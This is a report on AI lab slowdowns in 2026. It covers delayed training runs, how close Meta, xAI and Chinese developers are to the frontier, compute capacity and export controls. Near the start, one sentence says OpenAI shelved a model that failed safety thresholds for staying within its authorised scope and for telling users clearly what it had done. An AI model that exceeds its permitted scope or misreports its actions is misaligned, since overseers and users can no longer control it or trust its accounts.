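The pause also did not stop OpenAI from selling models it had already finished. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's call for a slowdown.

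At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had missed two safety thresholds, one for staying within its authorised scope and one for telling users clearly what it had done, according to *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. OpenAI instead offered GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to Astra on core agent tasks at a fifth of the price. Shelving Astra therefore gave rivals less of an opening than it might have. They continued with their own plans, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a cheaper Claude model and a Google workplace agent among the early October launches.

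### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's November delay more closely matches the kind of slowdown Amodei has called for, because no incident forced it. The company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls the delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

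Six weeks is close to the median time a model stays at the top of Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, twice Fable 5's margin over GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic may be giving up more than that, since the research group METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

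OpenAI's leaders, Altman and president Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. UA.News mentions no matching delay at OpenAI. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so customers had new models to use while the next one was delayed.

People outside Anthropic cannot easily verify the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original start date and will not see the new one. Tech Trenches still accepts that the company delayed something, since Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

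These pauses were too short to show whether rivals change the speed of their research when one lab slows. They lasted days or weeks, while a frontier model takes months to develop, so most of what rivals released during them was already nearly finished. If OpenAI or Google responded to Anthropic's delay by stepping up training, the result would appear only in models released in 2027. The 2026 evidence mainly shows that rivals kept releasing models when one lab paused.

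The pauses also suggest that a lab may not always lose ground by slowing down. Parrack argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might avoid enough of these delays to be just as fast overall. This is possible only if caution prevents such problems, and OpenAI's September incident happened after it had already paused once and moved resources to safety.

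### The argument that someone else would build it anyway

AI companies often justify staying at the frontier by arguing that if a careful lab stopped, its competitors would build the same systems slightly later, and the careful lab would lose its influence over how they did it. Martin finds a "collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that if somebody can invent a technology, somebody eventually will.

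Anthropic adds a more hopeful claim, which it calls a "race to the top". It expects other companies to adopt responsible practices once it shows that these are compatible with success. In recruitment, for example, Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice.

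Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy fits the replaceability argument. The policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models improve, and it had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The revised version no longer commits Anthropic to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if a rival is only weeks behind, a pause gives up the lead without stopping others from building the dangerous system.

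By June, Anthropic had made a new pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called it a promise that the company would never have to keep. Anthropic dropped that condition for its November delay. Its February policy did not require it to slow down alone, so the delay is voluntary, and Anthropic still decides when it ends.

The removal test supports part of the replaceability argument, because another developer would usually reach a stopped lab's level within months. But a few months may be valuable if the purpose is to gain time for safety work. The argument also applies to only one lab at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each truthfully say that the other two would replace it, but that does not mean anyone would replace all three as quickly if they slowed together.

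A leading lab that keeps racing may also speed up its competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that when Anthropic pursues the frontier, other companies copy that pursuit as well as any good practices. He adds that, by Amodei's own admission, a lab can race to the top from second place. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its influence over safety practices without being the lab that advances the frontier.

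Slowing down might even increase that influence, if other labs copy restraint as they copy other practices. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) studied fifty older methods of control, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Something similar happened in September, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and Altman promised that OpenAI would do so too.

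Giving evaluators access, however, is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than giving up part of its lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies start by publishing who can stop a dangerous project, a step designed so that no company would have to slow down to take it. The events of 2026 show that one lab can get another to promise more oversight, but not yet that it can get another to train more slowly.

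If one lab slows, it could also relieve pressure on the others, even if they never imitate it. If labs move faster than they think wise because they fear falling behind, each one that slows gives the rest less reason to hurry. This effect should be strongest when the slowing lab is clearly ahead. When two or three labs are nearly level, a rival still has to keep up with any that continue, and it may see the pause as a chance to take the lead.

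Investors also add pressure, though they did not visibly punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, WPXI reports. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

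## Whether second-tier US developers could take the lead

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind slowed together and other US firms did not, Meta or xAI would probably match the leaders' released models within a few months. From mid-August to October 2026, at least one of them was closer to the frontier in independent tests than any Chinese developer. It is less clear that either could then advance the frontier, because neither had led Epoch's index by the summer of 2026.

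### Whether the nearest follower is American or Chinese

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index covers all the main candidates. The table gives each group's best score on three dates in 2026. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the index changed between dates.

| Date | Frontier | Meta | xAI | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Muse Spark 1.1: 51 | Grok 4.5: 54 | Kimi K3: 57 |
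| 5 August | Claude Opus 5: 61 | Muse Spark 1.2: 54 | Grok 4.5: 54 | Kimi K3: 57 |
| 7 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Muse Spark 1.3: 48 | Grok 4.6: 44 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 44 |

The first two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Those rows probably use version 4.1, since older models kept their June scores. The September row uses version 4.3 scores from Artificial Analysis' announcement, except that the top Chinese scores come from a copy of the announcement in the newsletter The Code. Grok 4.6's score comes from a minor update, 4.3.2, which did not change Muse Spark 1.3's score of 48.

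In July the nearest follower was Chinese, but on 12 August xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61, just ahead of Kimi K3 and 2 points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By September Meta was the closest follower, 5 points behind the frontier, while the best Chinese models were 9 points behind. Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, on 12 October. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* then ranked Wonder Full fourth, behind three entries for Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models and ahead of every model from OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers.

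OpenAI and Google soon recovered. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second by mid-November.

Google's return to first place shows that public rankings are an imperfect guide to a developer's research. On 4 September Google ranked seventh, behind Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai as well as the two leaders (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Less than eight weeks later it was first. Google must have had much of that progress under way in September, so Meta had passed Google's public models but probably not its research.

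### xAI's rise, stall and recovery

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company came close to the frontier in just over two years. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, almost matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index.

xAI then fell behind. Grok 4.3 Beta, from the first half of 2026, scored 148.9 in Epoch AI's table, only about 2 points more than Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.9 in March. The 9-point gap equals almost eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. In November 2025 Musk had promised Grok 5 by the end of March and said it would be the world's smartest AI by a wide margin. It had still not appeared in June, as Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reports, and by then more than ten rivals had models that tested better than Grok 4. xAI stalled while it was building Colossus 2, one of the world's largest AI data centres, so a large supply of chips was not enough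 to keep it at the frontier.

xAI recovered within weeks. On the index as of mid-August, Grok 4.3 scored 38, Grok 4.5 (released on 8 July) scored 56 and Grok 4.6 scored 61. That put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released five weeks earlier. By then xAI had become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI, and SpaceX had raised money in a record IPO.

xAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut*. It also had help from Cursor, a popular AI coding tool whose parent company SpaceX planned to buy for a reported $60 billion. For Grok 4.6, xAI ran a longer supplemental stage of training and had Grok 4.5 write worked examples for the new model to learn from, as The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI* describes.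 xAI could go on producing examples of that kind if the leading labs stopped.

Grok 4.6 was weaker at programming than one would expect from its overall score. xAI reported that it solved 65.9% of the problems in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 26%, compared with about 34% for Sol. Artificial Analysis switched to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench in September, and Grok 4.6 went from level with Sol to 3 points behind. Programming is the most useful skill for building the next model, so this weakness counts against xAI as a successor to the leaders.

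Musk predicted in August that xAI's next version of Grok, 4.7, would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). On one narrow test, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which has AI agents do tax work, Grok 4.7 passed 5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. With scores this low, the 0.2-point gap between Grok and GPT-6 Astra means little, but Claude's lead is clearer.

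### Meta's rebuilt laboratory

Meta's Llama 4 disappointed when it came out in April 2025, and the company released no successor for a year. In mid-2025 Meta created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered rivals' researchers very large pay packages to join. Nine months later the division released its first model, Muse Spark.

Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Spark 52 points, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Muse Spark*, 2026). The model was weak at coding and multi-step tasks, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta presented it as proof that a redesigned architecture worked and could support larger models. The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that Muse Spark scored 154 on Epoch's index, 4 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2 below Claude Opus 4.7, both from the same month.

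Meta then improved quickly, but so did the leading labs. Artificial Analysis rescored the original Muse Spark at 43, and on the same scale version 1.1 reached 51 in July and version 1.2 reached 54 in August, a gain of 11 points in four months. In April Meta was at least 8 points behind the leader, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51. In August it was 7 points behind Claude Opus 5. So Meta did most of its catching up before Muse Spark came out, and roughly kept pace for the next four months.

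Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, 17 months after Llama 4. Fable 5, released in June, was the first model to score as high on version 4.3 of the index, which put Meta about three months behind.

That estimate depends heavily on which tests are used. On the later version 5 of the index, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.3* and *GPT-6 Astra*). That is a gap of 20 points, up from 5 in September. Version 5 includes scientific research tasks and a harder set of physics problems, which are closer to the work of advancing a frontier than most older tests. Muse Spark 1.3 may therefore have been less ready to take the lead than its September rank suggested. Meta has since replaced it with Muse Wonder.

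If the leaders had halted on 5 August with no better models in development, Meta would have needed about two and a half months to make up 7 points at its recent pace. The leaders did have better models in development, so Meta would have needed longer. Meta's pace might also drop without new models to learn from (see *How a follower's speed changes once the leader slows*).

If Meta took the lead, the US might not keep it for long, because anyone, including Chinese developers, can study and build on the models Meta releases openly. On 15 October the company released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offers the weights for download. For now, Meta shares only its weaker models this way; its strongest remain closed, as ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese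 Competition* (2026) notes.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have the money and chips to train a frontier model, but none was among the seven highest-ranked developers in September. Their businesses depend on the labs they would be trying to pass. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. Both rent computing power to the labs and sell the labs' models. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer and has invested in several.

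Microsoft has started to build an alternative, a reasoning model called MAI-Thinking-1, which the newsletter Smol AI covered in August. But Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub built Copilot Fusion, a coding product it released in the autumn, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

A slowdown would give these companies more reason to compete, since their customers would still want better models and the labs might need fewer of their chips. But they would start roughly where Meta was in mid-2025, with data centres and researchers but no model near the top. Meta needed nine months from there to release Muse Spark, and about 14 months to get within three months of the frontier. Microsoft or Amazon could perhaps go faster by hiring people from the slowed labs. They would matter little in a slowdown of a few months, but much more in one of two years.

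### Start-ups

The best-known American start-ups have far less money. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in 2025, a thirtieth of the reported price of Cursor's parent company.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 20 on the Intelligence Index, when the best models scored about three times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because Inkling 2 Mini is a small model that does well for its size. It reuses the same layers several times, so it needs fewer parameters. This design is original research, but it is not evidence that the company could train a frontier model.

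Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge because outsiders have no product to test. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with the stated aim of releasing no product before building a safe superintelligence. Reflection AI set out to build American open-weight models that could compete with Chinese ones.

A start-up could still find an important new method, as OpenAI did with o1, because early experiments can be small. Turning the method into the world's best model would take far more chips. The start-up would probably have to rent them from a larger company or sell itself to one, so its discovery would most likely reach the frontier through a firm such as Meta, SpaceX or Microsoft.

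### Whether these firms would stay out of a slowdown

The heads of the two closest firms disagreed about an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026. Musk agreed with Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that a slowdown was unnecessary. If both meant what they said, Meta would be more likely than xAI to stay outside a voluntary pact. Meta was also closer to the frontier than xAI that month.

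Musk's agreement is weak evidence of what he would do. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and launched xAI the same year. A follower also risks little by agreeing in principle, because a slowdown by the leaders would help it catch up. There was no pact for Musk to join in September, so his willingness to slow xAI was not tested.

SpaceX leases computing power to Anthropic, according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026). Lebanon24's *أكثر من 100 شركة تنضم إلى برنامج سبيس إكس للذكاء الفائق* credits such deals for SpaceX's data centres in Memphis with the surprise quarterly profit its AI unit made in the autumn. If Anthropic slowed and rented fewer chips, SpaceX would lose income but could use the spare chips to train Grok. It could also use them to run Grok Bot, its AI agent. In November Musk said that running Grok Bot cost too much relative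 to the revenue it brought in, and SpaceX cut users' weekly limits.

Meta released Muse Wonder within a month of Amodei's call for a slowdown and claimed it could rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The release is broadly consistent with Zuckerberg's remarks, but it does not show that Meta would refuse to join a pact, since OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models that autumn.

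### Why a law would bind them and a pact would not

An antitrust waiver would protect members of a voluntary pact from prosecution for agreeing to limit their research, but it would not oblige outsiders such as Meta to limit theirs. Members could also leave unless they had signed an enforceable contract. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution made a similar point to AP about outside evaluators, saying that companies control the arrangement until they make firm public commitments.

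A federal law would apply to companies whether or not they agreed to it. Meta and SpaceX could not easily escape it by moving abroad, since most of their AI staff and data centres are in the United States. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that governments could also limit the electricity and water available to data centres. That would restrain second-tier firms as much as the leaders, because both need power for their chips.

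The wording of a law would determine how far followers could go. A cap on the size of training runs would restrain Meta and xAI immediately. A rule that applied only above the leaders' current level of capability would let them catch up but not overtake. The frontier would not advance under such a rule, but the leading labs would lose their commercial advantage, which gives them a reason to prefer limits that apply to everyone from the start.

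Trump's opposition makes such a law unlikely soon, so a pact among the leading labs is more realistic. The pact would be fragile if Meta stayed out, because Meta is only a few months behind and would catch up, and any member that had promised to slow only if its competitors did would be free to speed up again.

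## Who has enough computing power to train a frontier model

Outside the leading labs, xAI and Meta clearly have enough chips to train a frontier model. China has enough in total, but many companies share them. Chinese firms also get close to half of their supply by smuggling chips in or renting them abroad, which leaves that supply exposed to American rules. Europe has very few chips. Followers find it harder to match the leaders' compute for experiments, which require far more chips than a single training run.

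### How much compute a training run takes

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they actually reach. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

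A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's largest published estimate of a model's training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Training it in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s.

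No estimate exists for the closed models that lead in late 2026, but training them probably took more computing power than Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If training runs had grown equally fast since Grok 4, a run in November 2026 would need about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or nearly 800,000 H100s for 90 days. Training runs may well have grown more slowly than data centres, since labs also use their chips to serve customers. A follower therefore needs between 160,000 and 800,000 H100s for 90 days, or fewer for longer.

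A lab needs compute for experiments and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run, and they take more compute than that run does. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models and used the rest to try more approaches and serve more users.

### Clusters outside the leading labs

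Epoch AI compares clusters built from different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The table shows how long each site would need for a training run the size of Grok 4's if all the site's chips worked on it at 40% utilisation.

| Site | Owner | Origin of chips | Capacity (H100e) | Days for a Grok 4-size run |
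|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | US | About 1.2 million | 12 |
| Prometheus | Meta | US | More than 300,000 | Under 50 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX (tenant: Anthropic) | US | 200,000 in February 2025 | 72 |
| Horinger | Huawei | China | 81,000 | 180 |
| Mistral's first site, as announced | Mistral | US | About 45,000 | 320 |
| An EU gigafactory, as planned | Public and private partners | Probably US | About 250,000 | 58 |

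Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the world's largest operational AI data centre. Epoch AI put its power at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Its computing capacity in the table is derived from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 could complete even the larger training run, of 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in about two months.

xAI has not needed anything like the whole site for one model. It trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of GB300 chips, each worth roughly 2.5 H100s, which is probably no more than a fifth of Colossus 2.

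Meta's Prometheus also held the record for the largest site at some point after June 2025. The record that June was 300,000 H100 equivalents, so Prometheus must be larger than that. Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Owning a building and controlling what runs in it

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns, and the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built and which set the June 2025 record. Ownership statistics therefore overstate the computing power Amazon and Microsoft could use for their own models while their leases last, and understate what OpenAI and Anthropic can use.

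If the leading labs gave up some of these leases in a slowdown, second-tier American developers could rent the chips immediately, while Chinese developers would need the US government's permission. But the leading labs would still need many of the chips to serve their customers.

Export licences give the US government similar influence over data centres abroad, because nearly all the best chips use American designs. A licence can specify who may use the chips as well as who may buy them. This influence is strongest before the chips are delivered, because a foreign owner that later broke the terms would lose future chips and support but keep the chips it already had.

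### Chinese clusters

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best-documented large Chinese cluster that runs on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to estimate when each building opened, partly by checking whether its rooftop cooling fans were moving. It estimates that the site grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, about as fast as the world record for cluster size grew. Epoch expects the site to reach 104,000 by the end of 2026 but only 141,000 by early 2028.

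At 40% utilisation, Horinger would need six months to train a model the size of Grok 4 and more than two years for the larger run. Both would probably take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of the hardware idle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

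Some Chinese developers may have overcome these problems. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's average in 2026, the cluster had about 30,000 H100e of computing power. That is far too little to train a frontier model in a few months, but a completed run of that size would show that the software can work.

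China's Nvidia chips are harder to locate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That many chips would be enough for a frontier training run if one developer had them all in one place.

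Public documents suggest that China's restricted Nvidia chips are spread out. According to Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, Reuters found more than $3.2 billion of Chinese projects whose plans call for these chips. One proposed facility, in Fujian, would cost $873 million, about a seventh of Epoch's estimate of Horinger's cost. Construction has not started on some of the others. But such documents would not include the biggest private buyers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

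### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

American rules long barred Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled ones another fifth, Hindustan Times reports. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of US cloud compute could be adding more than 60% to China's supply. IFP's estimate implies that renting adds about 30% to the compute China gets from other sources.

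Rented chips matter more for training than their number suggests, because they are modern and already linked into large clusters. Moonshot has been accused of training partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

In late 2026 the US Commerce Department made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Z.ai reportedly delayed releases. Tom's Hardware notes that data centres elsewhere in Asia have more capacity than they can rent out. These effects came quickly, which supports the view in Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*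 that smuggling and foreign rental are only partial solutions for China and are vulnerable to new American rules.

The rules hurt small developers most. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not profitable, and the large technology companies are ahead of them in the queue for the best Chinese-made chips, according to Hindustan Times. Yet these three labs make most of the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in 2026. The companies with the most chips are therefore mostly not the ones with the best models. Some of the shortage may be temporary, because middlemen could find capacity in countries that the rules do not yet cover well, such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

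### The Gulf and Europe

The largest planned Gulf site is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 and OpenAI announced in May 2025. Its planned power is one gigawatt, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in September 2026. G42 is building the site and OpenAI is a tenant, so a US law that slowed OpenAI would also slow its work there.

Washington also controls the supply of chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or almost 90,000 H100e. That is roughly as much computing power as Horinger has. Neither company has a model near the frontier, so a Gulf state that wanted to continue without the Americans would need a developer as well as a data centre. A Chinese developer would be an obvious candidate, but US licences are meant to prevent that. Epoch AI also warned in April 2026 that the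 war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Europe has under 5% of the world's frontier AI compute, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the Japanese bank MUFG that draws on Epoch's data. Mistral announced in June 2025 that its first large site, near Paris, would have 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Even using every chip, that site would need most of a year to repeat Grok 4's training.

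The European Commission has planned up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of them could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in two months if its chips were as fast as the GB300. Such a site would be out of date soon after it opened if the leading labs kept advancing, but if they had halted, it might let a European developer train a competitive model, provided the developer did not have to share it with researchers and companies across the continent.

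### What the different compute ratios count

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from 3.5:1 to 25:1. They differ mostly because some compare countries, while others compare individual labs or chipmakers.

Parrack uses a US-to-China ratio of 9 to 1 for total AI compute, but only about 3.5 to 1 when comparing one leading US lab with a Chinese counterpart. Heffernan cites IFP's figure of about 16 to 1 for training compute at the top labs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider gives 10 or 12 to 1, but he compares the rest of the world with China and includes chips that Chinese firms use through the cloud.

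| Ratio | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project | Advanced chips in the US and China in 2024 |
| 7 to 1 | Epoch AI | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | Total AI compute of each country in 2026 |
| 10 or 12 to 1 | Council on Foreign Relations | The rest of the world against China, including cloud access |
| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack | One leading US lab and one Chinese counterpart |
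| 16 to 1 | IFP, in Heffernan | Training compute at top labs |
| 25 to 1 | Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 |

The national ratios are more consistent than they look. Later estimates should be higher, because America's share of new compute rose from just over 60% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The estimates are also imprecise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If 2.8 million corresponds to a ratio of 9 to 1, that range gives ratios from about 14 to 1 down to 5 to 1, which covers nearly every national figure in the table.

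The gap between individual labs is smaller than the national gap because the United States divides its compute among more large companies and uses more of it to serve customers. The ratios of 3.5 to 1 and 16 to 1 are harder to reconcile. If both compared one American lab with one Chinese lab, the American lab would have to devote more than four times as large a share of its chips to training as the Chinese lab, which is implausible. More likely, the 16-to-1 ratio is based on several American labs combined or on a lower estimate of Chinese supply.

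The single-lab ratio is the most useful one for judging whether a follower could reach leaders that have halted. With 3.5 times fewer chips, a Chinese lab could repeat a 90-day American run in about ten and a half months, or sooner if it found more efficient methods, so a lack of compute would delay it but not stop it. Compute would be a bigger obstacle to advancing the frontier at the leaders' old pace, because the follower would need to run as many experiments each month as the leaders did. *How a follower's speed changes once the leader slows* covers how a compute ratio translates into months.

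### Whether China could pool its chips

The Chinese government might order companies to pool their chips in one national project, while American chips stayed divided among competitors. Parrack lists this as the first objection to relying on America's compute advantage.

The AI Futures Project considered a case in which China pools its compute in a national project. Using 2024 figures, it estimated that China had 15% of the world's advanced compute. It assumed that the project could gather two thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, while the leading American company had 15 to 20%. The American company would still have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project. The forecasters considered these assumptions generous to China, because they assumed that China would centralise its compute quickly and that the United States would hardly centralise at all.

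By Epoch's count, China's share of world compute has since fallen to about 10%. A project with two thirds of that would have under 7% of the world total, and the same American company would have two to three times as much.

Pooling looks more powerful if the American labs have halted, because the project would then have a fixed target. Without the quarter that is rented, about 2.1 million H100e of ChinaTalk's total would remain. A project with two thirds of that would have 1.4 million, more than Colossus 2, and could in theory complete the larger run in under two months.

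In practice China could not use those chips as one cluster. They sit in many buildings, and a training run needs chips to exchange results constantly over very fast links. They also come from different manufacturers and generations, and slower chips slow down faster ones. A pooled project would have to train its main model at a few of the largest sites and use the others for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data, which need less communication between sites. The other sites would still help a great deal, because those uses take up most of a developer's compute.

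Pooling chips would also disrupt the companies already using them. The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese businesses use AI models at about 40% of the American level, and that this is the largest source of demand for running models in China. Surveillance and recommendation systems use an unknown further amount of computing power. Taking two thirds of all chips would shut down much of this activity at a time when Beijing wants AI used throughout the economy.

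The AI Futures Project's scenario had China begin pooling its computing power in 2026, but there is little sign that it did. Late that year, Alibaba was planning to train more of its models on its own chips, while smaller developers were looking for compute abroad. This is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it saw a chance to overtake American labs that had halted.

If US labs slowed without halting, they could match a pooled Chinese project with a small share of their compute. If the United States had nine times China's compute and China put half of its own into research, US labs could match that half with about 6% of theirs. The AI Futures Project's milder rule, which leaves 5% for making models more capable, would give US labs almost as much compute for this work as China. However, several labs would share that 5%, so a single Chinese project could still be larger than any one of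 theirs.

### How many chips China will be able to make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also much slower, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4% of the 23 million equivalents that Nvidia would produce.

Even that overstates how much Huawei adds for training. Half of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed with slower memory for the first stage of answering a user's request. About 430,000 of the others depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

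The main bottleneck for Chinese AI chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun to produce HBM3, which South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch expects it to make the equivalent of only about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

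Processors are a second constraint, and by 2028 they may matter more than memory. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon in each package and linking thousands of chips into one system, but Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

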